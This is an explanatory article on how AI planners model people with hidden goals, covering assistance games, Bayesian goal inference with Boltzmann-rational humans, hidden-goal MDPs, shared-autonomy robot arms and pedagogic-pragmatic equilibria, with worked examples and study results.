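# Human behaviour models in AI planning: hidden goals and adaptation to observed robot actions

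## Planning around a person whose goal is hidden

In AI planning, a human behaviour model is a rule that predicts what a person will do next. An AI system that acts alongside someone needs one to plan well, because the results of its actions depend partly on what the person does. Usually the system cannot see what the person wants and has to infer it from their actions. Much of the research comes from robotics, so researchers often use "robot" for any AI system that acts alongside a person, including software with no body, though some prefer "assistant".

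Suppose someone is building a house in Minecraft, a video game whose world is made of blocks, from a blueprint that only they can see. A software assistant on the same site can also place and break blocks. When the person marks out the edge of a foundation, the assistant digs out the inside. When the assistant later builds the walls too high and the person breaks one of the extra blocks, it breaks the others. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that behaves this way. Their site measures 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and each cell can hold any of ten block types, including air. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, too many for any program to check one by one.

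The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In the Minecraft game, that means where each block is, where the two players stand and what they carry. An action is a single move, such as placing or breaking a block, walking or doing nothing. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the person and the assistant each have one. The reward is a score for each step. In the game, it measures how much closer the step has brought the building to the blueprint, so a correct block earns +1 and a wrong one −1. The blueprint is the hidden goal, written θ. Only the person knows it, and the reward depends on it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a coding assistant, θ could be a set of test cases that the finished program should pass.

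### The assistance game

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) combine these pieces into a two-player game, a situation where each player's payoff depends on what both players do. They named the game CIRL, after the paper's title, but most later work calls it an assistance game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the state changes, a set Θ of possible goals, a reward function, a starting distribution over states and goals, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

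Chance first draws a starting state and a goal. The person sees both. The robot sees only the state, though it knows how likely each goal was to begin with. At every step the players choose actions aᴴ (the human's) and aᴿ (the robot's), see what the other did, and receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Then the state changes and they go again. Their common aim is to make the expected total as large as possible:

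J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

Here πᴴ is the person's policy, πᴿ is the robot's, and E is the average over goals, chance events and random choices.

A robot can share a person's reward without copying the person's behaviour. In an interview with Filan for the AI X-risk Research Podcast, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a robot that watches somebody's morning routine. If the robot adopts the reward it infers as its own, it washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. In an assistance game, it makes the coffee while the person is still washing.

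In one version of the game, from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the person moves first in each round and the robot replies. In another, from *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the goal can change from round to round, and the robot has to choose its reply based only on the person's action. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues also point out that the game is hard even when both players want exactly the same thing, because each human action has to earn reward and also give the robot evidence about the goal, and the best action for one purpose may be poor for the other.

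### Inferring the goal

The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises it after each human action by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ)

The robot assigns a probability to each goal the person might have, and researchers call this set of probabilities the robot's belief. After the person acts, the robot updates the probability of each goal θ from b(θ) to b′(θ). It multiplies each b(θ) by the chance that a person with that goal would have taken that action, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

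The factor on the right is the human model, and somebody has to supply it. Assuming that people never err would be a poor choice, since a single slip would have probability zero under the true goal and would rule that goal out for good. The usual remedy is to model the person as Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

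πᴴ(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s when the goal is θ, and the sum runs over every available action a′. When the rationality parameter β is 0, the modelled person picks at random. As β grows, the choices concentrate on the best action, or spread evenly over the best ones if several tie.

Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals, θ₁ or θ₂, and can take action A or B. Action A is worth one unit more than B if the goal is θ₁ and one unit less if it is θ₂. With β = 1, the probability of A is e/(e + 1), or 0.73, under θ₁ and 1/(1 + e), or 0.27, under θ₂. Because the goals start out equally likely, seeing the person do A raises the robot's belief in θ₁ from 0.5 to 0.73. If the person does A again, the probability of both actions is 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 under θ₁ and 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.07 under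 θ₂, so the belief in θ₁ rises to about 0.88.

Each A multiplies the odds on θ₁ by e, about 2.7, and each B divides them by e, so an A followed by a B leaves the odds unchanged. The rationality parameter β sets how fast the belief changes. With β = 3, a single A would take the belief to 0.95, and with β = 0 the robot would learn nothing however long it watched. If a designer sets β too high, the robot therefore becomes overconfident after only a few observations.

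*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several justifications for the Boltzmann formula. It satisfies Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on the other options available. It is the maximum-entropy distribution (roughly, the one that assumes least) among those that match certain constraints drawn from observed behaviour. It also describes an agent that must spend energy to find out which option is best. The same paper points to random-utility models as an alternative. In these models, which are common in marketing research, a person picks the option with the highest value after random noise is added to each. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning. This matters in long interactions, because a modelled person with a fixed β and fixed values is as likely to make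 a given mistake on the hundredth block as on the first.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the formula beyond physical actions to any choice from a set of options, whether the options are stated or implied by the situation. The Alignment Newsletter gives the example of a person who switches a robot off. The person could have let it continue, and a Boltzmann-rational person would probably have done so if the robot had the right reward function, so the robot can treat being switched off as evidence that its estimate of that function is wrong.

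### Acting before the goal is certain

A robot seldom needs to be certain of a person's goal before helping, and waiting for certainty would often make its help come too late. Under the Minecraft scoring, a block that belongs to the house with probability p scores 2p − 1 on average. In the example above, a block that belongs only to the house θ₁ has an expected score of 0 at the start, 0.46 after the first A and 0.76 after the second. Placing it is therefore worthwhile after one action, unless waiting to see more would score higher. Some help needs hardly any inference. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that an assistant can dig a foundation knowing very little about the house, but needs specific information to add the final decorations.

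Weighing immediate help against information that would be useful later is a standard planning problem. In a Markov decision process, the decision-maker sees the whole state, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, hides part of the state and gives the decision-maker only evidence about it. The usual approach treats the decision-maker's belief about the hidden part as part of the state and works out how each action would change both the world and that belief. In an assistance game, the hidden part is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if both players follow an optimal pair of policies, the robot does no worse by remembering only the current state and its belief about θ.

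Once a designer fixes the person's policy, the person can be treated as part of the environment, and the problem becomes a POMDP for one agent, often called an assistance POMDP. Even then, only small cases can be solved exactly. AssistanceZero, the algorithm that trained the Minecraft assistant, approximates a solution with a neural network and a search over possible moves.

### One model, two jobs

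The robot uses the human model both to infer the person's goal from past actions and to predict what the person will do next. In the example, after one A, the robot predicts another A with probability 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27, or 0.61. Such a prediction would be useful even if the robot had the blueprint, because two builders who reach for the same block waste a move. In one of the behaviours that Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate, the Minecraft assistant finishes the roof while the person works on another part of the house. *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* (2022) lists both uses among the typical ones for human models, and adds that robots can use predictions of a person's response to steer the interaction.

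Forecasts can be quite wrong and still useful if the robot keeps correcting them. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, reports a study in which 234 people, recruited online, worked on route-planning puzzles with a robot avatar. One version of the robot computed the best joint plan at the start and stuck to its part. Another recomputed the joint plan after every target the person reached. Teams with the replanning robot finished significantly faster, and participants preferred it, especially early on. Both versions optimistically modelled the person as a perfect partner who follows the best joint plan, so the gain came from updating the plan based on where the person had gone.

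Errors in inferring a person's goal, θ, are harder to catch than errors in predicting what happens next, because the robot observes the next state but never observes θ. The same flaws in a model can cause both kinds of error. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which proposes an alternative to Boltzmann rationality, argues that a model that cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known cannot recover the right reward from behaviour alone. Predicting the behaviour of people whose goals are known is therefore a fair test of whether to trust the model when goals are hidden.

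When a person gives feedback first and the robot acts afterwards, a designer can decide once how the robot should interpret the feedback. Rohin Shah writes in the Alignment Newsletter that the assistance game, in which the robot learns and acts at the same time, is murkier. He explains that the robot's interpretation of the person affects its actions, which change the person's options at the next step.

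### Three forms of the human model

The worked example assumed that the person's probability of doing A depended on the goal and the situation, but not on the robot's earlier actions. Researchers have made this assumption in three different forms.

πᴴ(a | s, θ): the state-only human acts on the goal and on the situation as it stands, however the robot helped to bring that situation about.

πᴴ(a | h, θ), where h is the history of states and robot actions: the history-conditioned human also takes account of what they have seen the robot do, so the same situation can lead to different actions after different robot conduct.

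πᴴ ∈ argmax J(π, πᴿ), with the maximum taken over all human policies π: the policy-responding human knows the robot's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that have not come up, and plays the best response to it, the policy that earns most against it.

Researchers disagree about which of these to assume. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) use more than one in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. They first write the human policy as a function of the state and the person's type, then add the history to model people who change their behaviour in response to the robot.

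The choice changes what the robot should conclude from the same evidence. Suppose the robot did A itself between the person's first A and second A, and this person tends to copy the robot. Then the second A was likely under either goal. In the extreme case, where it was equally likely under both, the belief should stay at 0.73, whereas the state-only model would raise it to 0.88.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the state-only human with the policy-responding human using an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from a stack of two blocks. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block at the side. A faultless builder who ignores the robot would always make this move for the first shape and would make it half the time for the second, so the robot's belief in the first shape rises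 only from one half to two thirds. A builder who anticipates how the robot will interpret the move would start with the side block only for the first shape, and with the top block for the second. If the robot assumes this kind of builder, it can identify the shape from the first move.

In an example from *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), the person does not know the robot's objective, and the robot's best plan depends on how it models the person. It does best to carry two plates if it models them as rational, and one if it models them as simply trusting.

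Dragan gives three reasons not to model people as rationally solving the whole game. First, the computation is intractable. Second, when the person's and the robot's rewards differ, the game has many equilibria (stable combinations of policies), and the robot could not tell which one the person was playing. Third, people do not make everyday decisions that way. Nikolaidis and colleagues add that most real problems have several equilibria even when the rewards are identical.

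Laidlaw and colleagues use a state-only human in their formal model. They present this as a simplification, and cite the 2016 CIRL paper for the claim that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state a weaker result in that paper, that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. Since that belief sums up what has happened so far, the person in such a pair may still act differently in the same state, depending on what the robot has already learned.

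## People as goal pursuers who react only to the state of the world

A robot can strongly influence a person who is modelled as reacting only to the state of the world, because its actions change that state. If the robot opens a door, the person walks through, and if it digs the foundation, the person moves on to the walls. Under this assumption, the person would do the same if the wind had opened the door. They do not wait to see which door the robot opens next, or choose a route to show the robot where they are going.

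This assumption makes the designer's work much easier. The designer needs only one prediction for each state and goal, and can get it by watching people work alone or by calculating which actions serve each goal. The designer doesn't have to model what the person believes about the robot. The predictions also stay the same when the robot's policy changes, so the designer can improve that policy using a fixed model of the person. The assumption is still standard in research. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), the person's policy depends on the state and the goal, and in places on past states and the person's own past actions.

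### Hidden-goal MDPs

*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) examines how hard it is to help such a person well. In its hidden-goal MDP, the person and the assistant take turns. As in the assistance game, the goal never changes and is the only thing the assistant cannot see. The person's policy need not be good.

An assistant that knew the person's goal would face an ordinary Markov decision process in which the result of each action includes the person's response. When the goal is hidden, there is one such process for each possible goal, and the assistant does not know which one it is in. This looks like a relatively easy kind of POMDP, because the goal stays fixed and every human action may give evidence about it.

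In the worst case, planning to help a person whose goal is hidden is no easier than the general problem of planning with hidden information. Fern and Tadepalli proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even when the result of every action is certain. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and nobody knows a fast method for the hardest of them. The proof uses a person who acts at random and reveals almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Fern and Tadepalli call such cases pathological and then restrict how the person may behave.

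### Why a short-sighted assistant does well

In the restricted version, the helper action MDP, the assistant can prepare any one of the person's possible actions, for example by opening a door or proposing a folder to save a file in. The person's goal determines which actions are acceptable to them in each state. If the assistant has prepared an acceptable action, the person takes it and the assistant earns a reward of 1. Otherwise the person takes an acceptable action without help and loses nothing.

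Exact planning is still PSPACE-complete if the environment is stochastic. If outcomes are deterministic and the number of acceptable actions is bounded by a constant, minimizing the worst-case number of rejected offers is NP-complete. This minimization takes polynomial time if the person also has only one acceptable action for each state and goal.

A simple rule that looks only one step ahead comes close to the best possible result. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done. It then prepares the action that is acceptable under the largest share of them, weighting each goal by its starting probability.

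Suppose it prepares action a and the person does b instead. The person would have accepted a if it had suited their goal, so the assistant can cross off every goal that makes a acceptable. It can also cross off every goal that makes b unacceptable. If a suited at least half of the remaining probability, at least half has now gone. If a suited less than half, so did b, because the assistant had picked the most widely acceptable action, and only goals that suit b remain. Either way, each rejected offer at least halves the remaining probability. The true goal g always stays on the list, so the number of rejected offers n has a limit set by its starting probability P(g):

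n ≤ log₂(1 / P(g))

With 1,000 equally likely goals, the person rejects at most nine offers, however long the task lasts. The limit on the average number of rejections across goals is the entropy of the starting distribution, roughly the number of yes-or-no answers it takes to identify the goal. Fern and Tadepalli describe a tree-shaped environment in which any assistant's expected number of rejections is at least half the limit for equally likely goals. If the assistant starts with the wrong probabilities, the limit rises by the KL divergence, a measure of how far those probabilities are from the true ones.

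The guarantee depends on a person who always takes suitable help, never takes unsuitable help and loses nothing when the help is useless. This person does respond to what the assistant has just done, but Fern and Tadepalli keep the model state-only by including the latest offer in the state. A designer could add more of the robot's past conduct in the same way. Including all of it would turn the state-only human into a history-conditioned one, but would make the planning problem far larger. How restrictive the state-only assumption is therefore depends on what the designer leaves out of the state. Fern and Tadepalli leave out everything before the latest offer, and acknowledge that a person who is "agnostic about the assistant" may be unrealistic.

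### Shared autonomy and hindsight optimisation

Unhelpful assistance is harder to ignore when the person and the robot are moving the same arm. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) studies people who steer a robot arm with joysticks towards one of several objects while the robot adds its own movements. Many earlier systems first predicted the most likely object and then helped the person reach it, often more strongly as confidence grew, which can delay help for a long time. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested such a system on a feeding task. The system assisted for only 31% of the time on average and took 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold.

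Their own method treats each joystick input as evidence about the goal. The user model closely resembles the Boltzmann formula but uses costs instead of rewards, and the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The robot does not count its own movements as evidence. If it did, it would move towards the most likely object, observe that the hand was getting closer to that object, and become more confident although the user had done nothing.

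The robot then has to choose a movement. Exact planning is infeasible with continuous positions and movements, so Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called QMDP, or hindsight optimisation:

1. For each goal g, the robot estimates Q_g(x, u, a), the total remaining cost if the arm is at x, the user gives input u, the robot makes movement a, and the robot then acts as well as possible knowing that the goal is g.
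2. It averages these costs using its belief b: Q(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, u, a), summed over all goals.
3. It makes the movement with the lowest average cost, reads the next input, updates its belief and starts again. The 2017 system did this 50 times a second.

Suppose there are two objects, A on the left and B on the right, with the following costs (the numbers are invented).

| Movement | Cost if the goal is A | Cost if the goal is B | Average when A has probability 0.5 | Average when A has probability 0.9 |
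|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4.4 |
| Right | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7.6 |
| Forward | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Stop and ask | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the two objects are equally likely to be the person's goal, the robot moves forward, which is nearly ideal for both. It can help without knowing the goal because it never has to pick one. Once object A is likely enough to be the goal, the robot turns left.

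A robot using QMDP never asks about the goal. Asking costs 1 for the delay and then 4 for the best route, and the answer has no value in the calculation, which assumes that the robot will know the goal at the next step whatever it does now. Solving the problem exactly means finding one policy with the lowest average cost over all the goals, and that policy can treat two goals differently only after some evidence has separated them. QMDP instead finds the best policy for each goal separately and averages their costs. This average is never higher than the true cost and is often lower. If the user's inputs left the goal unclear for a while, the true cost of moving forward might be more than 5, and asking would have been better.

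Javdani and colleagues expect to lose little by not having the robot act to gather information, since a person holding a joystick supplies evidence all the time and people find it frustrating when a machine keeps questioning them. This limitation comes from QMDP, and a state-only human model does not require it. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot also predicts actions from the state and the goal, allowing for several policies per goal. It then finds the states where those predictions differ most between goals, because the person's next action there would best tell the goals apart.

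In their experiments, Javdani and colleagues simplified further by computing the costs as if the user would let go of the joystick and the robot would finish alone. They then used the human model only to infer the goal, so a bad prediction of the user's later inputs could not make the plan worse.

### What happened when people used it

In the 2015 study, ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup, each once with hindsight optimisation and once with a system that predicted one goal and blended its help with the user's input. They were faster with hindsight optimisation (p = 0.006) and used less joystick input (p = 0.021). They rated whether they would like to use each system on a seven-point scale, giving blending 4.9 on average and hindsight optimisation 4.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. They felt significantly more in control with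 blending.

The 2017 paper adds a harder task, in which 23 people used a robot arm to spear bites of food with a fork. Javdani and colleagues excluded one participant from the analysis. Participants succeeded more often with hindsight optimisation than with blending (p = 0.0498, only just significant) or with no assistance (p = 0.021). They were also faster with it than with either alternative (p < 0.001), and this time they preferred it. A fully autonomous robot was even faster, but it chose the bite itself.

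These results are good evidence that a state-only model can support useful help, but they also include behaviour that the model rules out. Some people in the grasping study who preferred hindsight optimisation changed their strategy to let the robot do most of the work, giving just enough input to correct it. One of them never pushed the joystick along one axis in any of the three trials, because the robot was already moving towards all the objects along that axis. When someone steps in only to correct the robot, giving no input may be a sign of agreement. The robot could not use that sign, because its probabilities stayed the same when it received no input. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes users do not adapt to the assistance, and they identify this as something to fix.

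### Users who sometimes reject good advice

In Fern and Tadepalli's model, the person accepts every suitable offer. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) models a user who accepts a suggestion with probability q and otherwise follows their own policy. The assistant knows the task but may have to learn the user's habits.

They show that the best actions for the task can make bad suggestions. A user first chooses left or right. Left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Right leads to a second choice, in which right earns 1 and left loses 1. An inexperienced user would go left at once, and would choose at random if they ever reached the second choice. Alone, they earn 0.5. If the assistant suggests right both times, the expected reward is

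q² + (1 − q)/2

which exceeds 0.5 only when q is above one half. At q = 0.25 it is 0.44, because the user sometimes accepts the first suggestion and then ignores the second.

The remedy is for the assistant to include the user's habits in its planning. It treats each suggestion as an action that has its intended effect with probability q and otherwise leads to whatever the user would have done. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, and Dieckow and Murena state that in every state its best policy leaves the user at least as well off as they would be alone. This is true even of an assistant that always suggests the action that would be best if the user then carried on alone, because a user who accepts does at least as well as before, and a user who refuses does what they would have done anyway.

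The guarantee requires the assistant to know both the user's own policy and the chance of acceptance. That chance may vary with the state and the suggestion, but not with the history, so the guarantee does not cover a user who trusts the assistant less after bad advice. An assistant that does not know the policy and the chance of acceptance can estimate them from the user's choices, but the guarantee then no longer applies. Dieckow and Murena tested the method only on simulated users in a grid world. The assistant did worst when it greatly overestimated the chance of acceptance. In one hand-made environment, when the chance of acceptance was 0.3 or below, an assistant that had to learn about the user did as well as one that knew the user from the start.

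### Are the state and the goal enough for an optimal human policy?

Designers could defend modelling people as reacting only to the state of the world by arguing that an ideal partner would do so. Laidlaw and colleagues read the 2016 CIRL paper this way, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac write that the person's best policy generally also depends on the robot's belief, because that belief affects what the robot will do.

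The 2016 theorem supports Lazarski and Fernández Fisac. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not the goal. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a list of instructions, one for each goal they might have. The person follows the instruction for their own goal. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP, so the best list can change when the coordinator's belief about the goal changes, even if the state does not.

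A small example shows that the belief can matter. A person wants either red or blue parts, with equal probability, and the game lasts three rounds. In each round the person either works, which earns 1, or points, which earns nothing. The robot sees which they did and fetches a part, which earns 3 if the colour is right. In the best plan, a person who wants red always works, and one who wants blue points in the first round and then works. The robot knows the colour immediately, and the pair earns 12 for red and 11 for blue. A state-only human cannot follow this plan, because the state is the same in every round, so someone who is certain to point in the first round has to point in all three. The best state-only policy earns 12 for red and 9 for blue.

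Adding the round number to the state would fix this example. That would not be enough if chance determined whether the person could point in the first round, because the right action in the second round would then depend on whether the robot already knew the colour.

A model of the person needs only the state and the goal when the robot's belief makes no difference to what the person should do, or when the state records what the robot has learned. A half-built house in Minecraft partly does this because the blocks the person has placed are still standing, though the state does not show who placed them. Even in a building task, however, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a robot that assumes the person is working alone can complete the wrong shape.

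Planning around a state-only human can still be reasonable. The assistance POMDP is well defined for any fixed human policy, optimal or not, and an assistant needs a model of how people actually behave more than one of how they ideally would. But the 2016 theorem does not justify the state-only model, so designers who choose it have to justify it by how well it predicts people.

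## People who respond to the robot's policy

The person who points in the first round to get blue parts gives up one unit of reward that they could have earned by working. Pointing is worthwhile only if the robot takes it to mean blue and fetches blue parts. To point for that reason, the person has to know how the robot will interpret the gesture and what the robot will do next. A model of such a person therefore has to include the robot's policy as well as the state and the goal.

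The argument for this model is that people who want a robot's help benefit when it understands what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of somebody who makes coffee while a robot watches. Making one cup efficiently teaches the robot little, so it would be better for the person to show it where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. A state-only model based on people working alone would not predict this teaching, which is wasted effort when nobody is learning. The assistance game needs no separate reward for teaching. Both players receive the same reward, so the person has a reason to teach whenever a better-informed robot would increase later reward by more than the lesson reduces it now.

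### The best pair of policies

The optimal joint policy is the pair (πᴴ, πᴿ) with the highest expected total reward J. Each policy in the pair is a best response to the other, because if one player could do better by changing alone, the change would raise the reward for both and produce a better pair. But two policies can be best responses to each other and still earn less than another pair, if both players would have to change at once to reach the better one.

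Games in which players share a reward but hold different information are called decentralised POMDPs, and general algorithms for them take time that is doubly exponential in the size of the problem. An assistance game is easier because the goal is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to the imaginary coordinator's POMDP, which has |S| · |Θ| hidden states, the number of world states times the number of goals. A game with 1,000 world states and ten goals therefore becomes a POMDP with 10,000 hidden states, which is still hard to solve but far more manageable.

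### Why expert demonstrations can teach badly

In apprenticeship learning, a person demonstrates a task and the robot then works alone. The standard approach is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from the person's behaviour by assuming the behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this assumption "demonstration by expert". Their expert takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores its effect on the robot's belief. They proved that when the robot assumes it is watching such an expert, the person can sometimes do better by acting differently.

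One example is a small office-supplies business. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. It will learn nothing more about θ, so its best choice is to act as if θ were equal to its average under the robot's belief. It makes 50 of each if that average lies between 4/9 and 5/9.

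An expert makes two staples if θ is below one half, two paperclips if θ is above it, and one of each only if θ is exactly one half. A robot that expects an expert and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and one half. The average of that range is one quarter, so the robot makes 90 staples. If the robot sees one of each, it makes 50 of each.

Now suppose that θ is 0.49, so the person values the two items almost equally.

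| The person makes | Reward now | The robot then makes | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The expert choice earns 0.02 more at first but 4.10 less afterwards. For any θ, making two staples yields a total of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips 92θ, and one of each 51. Making one of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). If the person adopts this rule, the robot's best replies stay the same, so the two policies are best responses to each other.

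Averaged over all values of θ, the expert and the robot earn 69, and the better demonstrator adds only about 0.27. The example proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but gives little evidence of how much this matters in practice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations on a grid where some places were more rewarding than others. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half, and the robot then started from a random place and moved alone. A simulated expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that place's location. A simulated teacher gave up some reward to follow a path whose features resembled those the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the same reward function. In one example, this path visited both of the rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot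 did significantly better after the teacher's paths than after the expert's.

The teacher did best when the robot expected some mistakes. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the teacher's path. If it expects perfection, it cannot distinguish between reward functions that share the same best path, so the teacher cannot show it which one is right.

The simulated teacher knew which learning algorithm the robot used. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users of such systems to start giving demonstrations designed to help the robot learn quickly, but they did not test this with people.

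### Pedagogic people and pragmatic robots

A robot can learn more from a person's action if it treats the action as teaching and infers why the person chose it over the alternatives. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) bases a solution to the assistance game on this idea. It calls a person pedagogic if they consider what their actions will teach the robot, and a robot pragmatic if it takes this into account when interpreting those actions.

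This could lead to an endless regress, because the person's choice depends on the robot's interpretation, which depends on how the person chooses. Fisac and colleagues avoid it by looking for a choice rule and an interpretation that fit each other. Their person follows a version of the Boltzmann formula:

πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

The value Q now depends on the robot's belief b. It covers everything the pair can expect to earn, including the better or worse help that will follow once the robot has interpreted aᴴ. The person sees the robot's action aᴿ before choosing, and the model assumes that they can work out the robot's belief, at least roughly. The robot updates that belief by Bayes' rule, using the same human policy:

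b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ)

The value Q depends on the robot's new belief b′, which depends on the human's policy πᴴ, which in turn depends on Q. A pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium is a solution in which all three are consistent with one another and the robot chooses its best action given its belief. Fisac and colleagues compute it by working backwards from the last step.

In one simulated cooking task, a person wants soup but the robot starts out thinking that they want salad. On the second turn the person waits, and a literal robot and a pragmatic robot interpret this same action differently. The literal robot does not expect to be taught. It assumes here that the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out that they want soup. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to remove any doubt, and concludes that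 the person wants soup.

Fisac and colleagues then compared the two approaches on a task with four equally likely recipes. The table shows the share of simulated meals that were made correctly.

| How the simulated person chooses | Person ignores the robot's inferences, robot is literal | Person is pedagogic, robot is pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (very noisy) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
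| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always picks the best action | 71% | 100% |

The comparison changes both players at once, and in the last column each has the right model of the other. It therefore measures how much a pair could gain by coordinating perfectly, not whether people would act as that coordination requires.

### Computing the joint plan

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reduction, the coordinator chooses a robot action and a list of instructions that assigns a human action to every possible goal. There are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| such lists, so the number of options grows exponentially with the number of goals. If the person and the robot can each prepare one of two ingredients or do nothing, the coordinator has 27 options at every step when there are two possible recipes, and 2,187 when there are six.

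In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed the lists from the calculation. A Bellman update works out the value of acting now from values already computed for the next step. At that point in the calculation, the planner has a candidate plan σ for the robot, which consists of an action aᴿ and a further plan v(aᴴ) for each human action the robot might see. The person knows the goal, so their best reply to this plan can be calculated directly:

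V_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · V_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ)

T is the probability that the state changes from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The other lists can be left out because each gives the person a worse or equally good action for at least one goal. Malik and colleagues proved that the result is still optimal and that the time and memory needed for each step fall by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

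The new update also works for people who make mistakes. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over human actions, weighted by how likely the person is to choose each one. These probabilities can follow the Boltzmann formula or another rule based on the actions' values. The modelled person still takes the robot's plan into account, but doesn't always choose the best response.

In a cooking game with two ingredients, the standard update took 4.4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and ran out of memory with four. The new update took about 0.3 seconds with six recipes. With three ingredients, the standard update had not finished after two hours, while the new update took five seconds.

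Malik and colleagues then examined the optimal solutions. In one game, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with meat. A person who wants soup makes tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting would be pointless for someone cooking alone, but making bread or meat could leave the robot unsure which recipe the person wants, because both recipes need them. In these tests, the optimal pair always cooked the right recipe, whereas pairs in which the person acted as if alone and the robot expected this failed up to half the time.

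A simulated person who taught the robot but made random errors still got the right recipe more than 90% of the time, but success was much lower without teaching. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which people had two moves to cook a recipe with a virtual robot, whose help they needed to succeed. They report encouraging evidence that people teach and that a robot trained to expect teaching can make better use of it, but they call the study very preliminary.

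### The inference ceiling

Literal robots can fail even when the person makes no mistakes. In the two-shape block game from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the low shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person adds a block, then the robot adds the last one. Each correct block earns +1 and each wrong block earns −1.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analyse the game through a hierarchy of four player models. Only R3 acts, and it chooses its actions using the other three.

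- H0 is a person who builds as if alone.
- R1 is a literal robot, which assumes that the person is H0.
- H2 is a pedagogic person, who anticipates how R1 will interpret and answer each action.
- R3 is a pragmatic robot, which assumes that the person is H2.

Suppose the true goal starts with probability b and the only other goal with probability b′. If H0 is faultless, k actions are equally good under the true goal and m under the other, where m is at least k. If all k of them are also among the m, then when R1 sees one of these actions, its belief in the true goal becomes

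m·b / (m·b + k·b′)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit the inference ceiling. R1 cannot exceed it by assuming the person is more rational, because H0 is already perfectly rational and has several equally good options.

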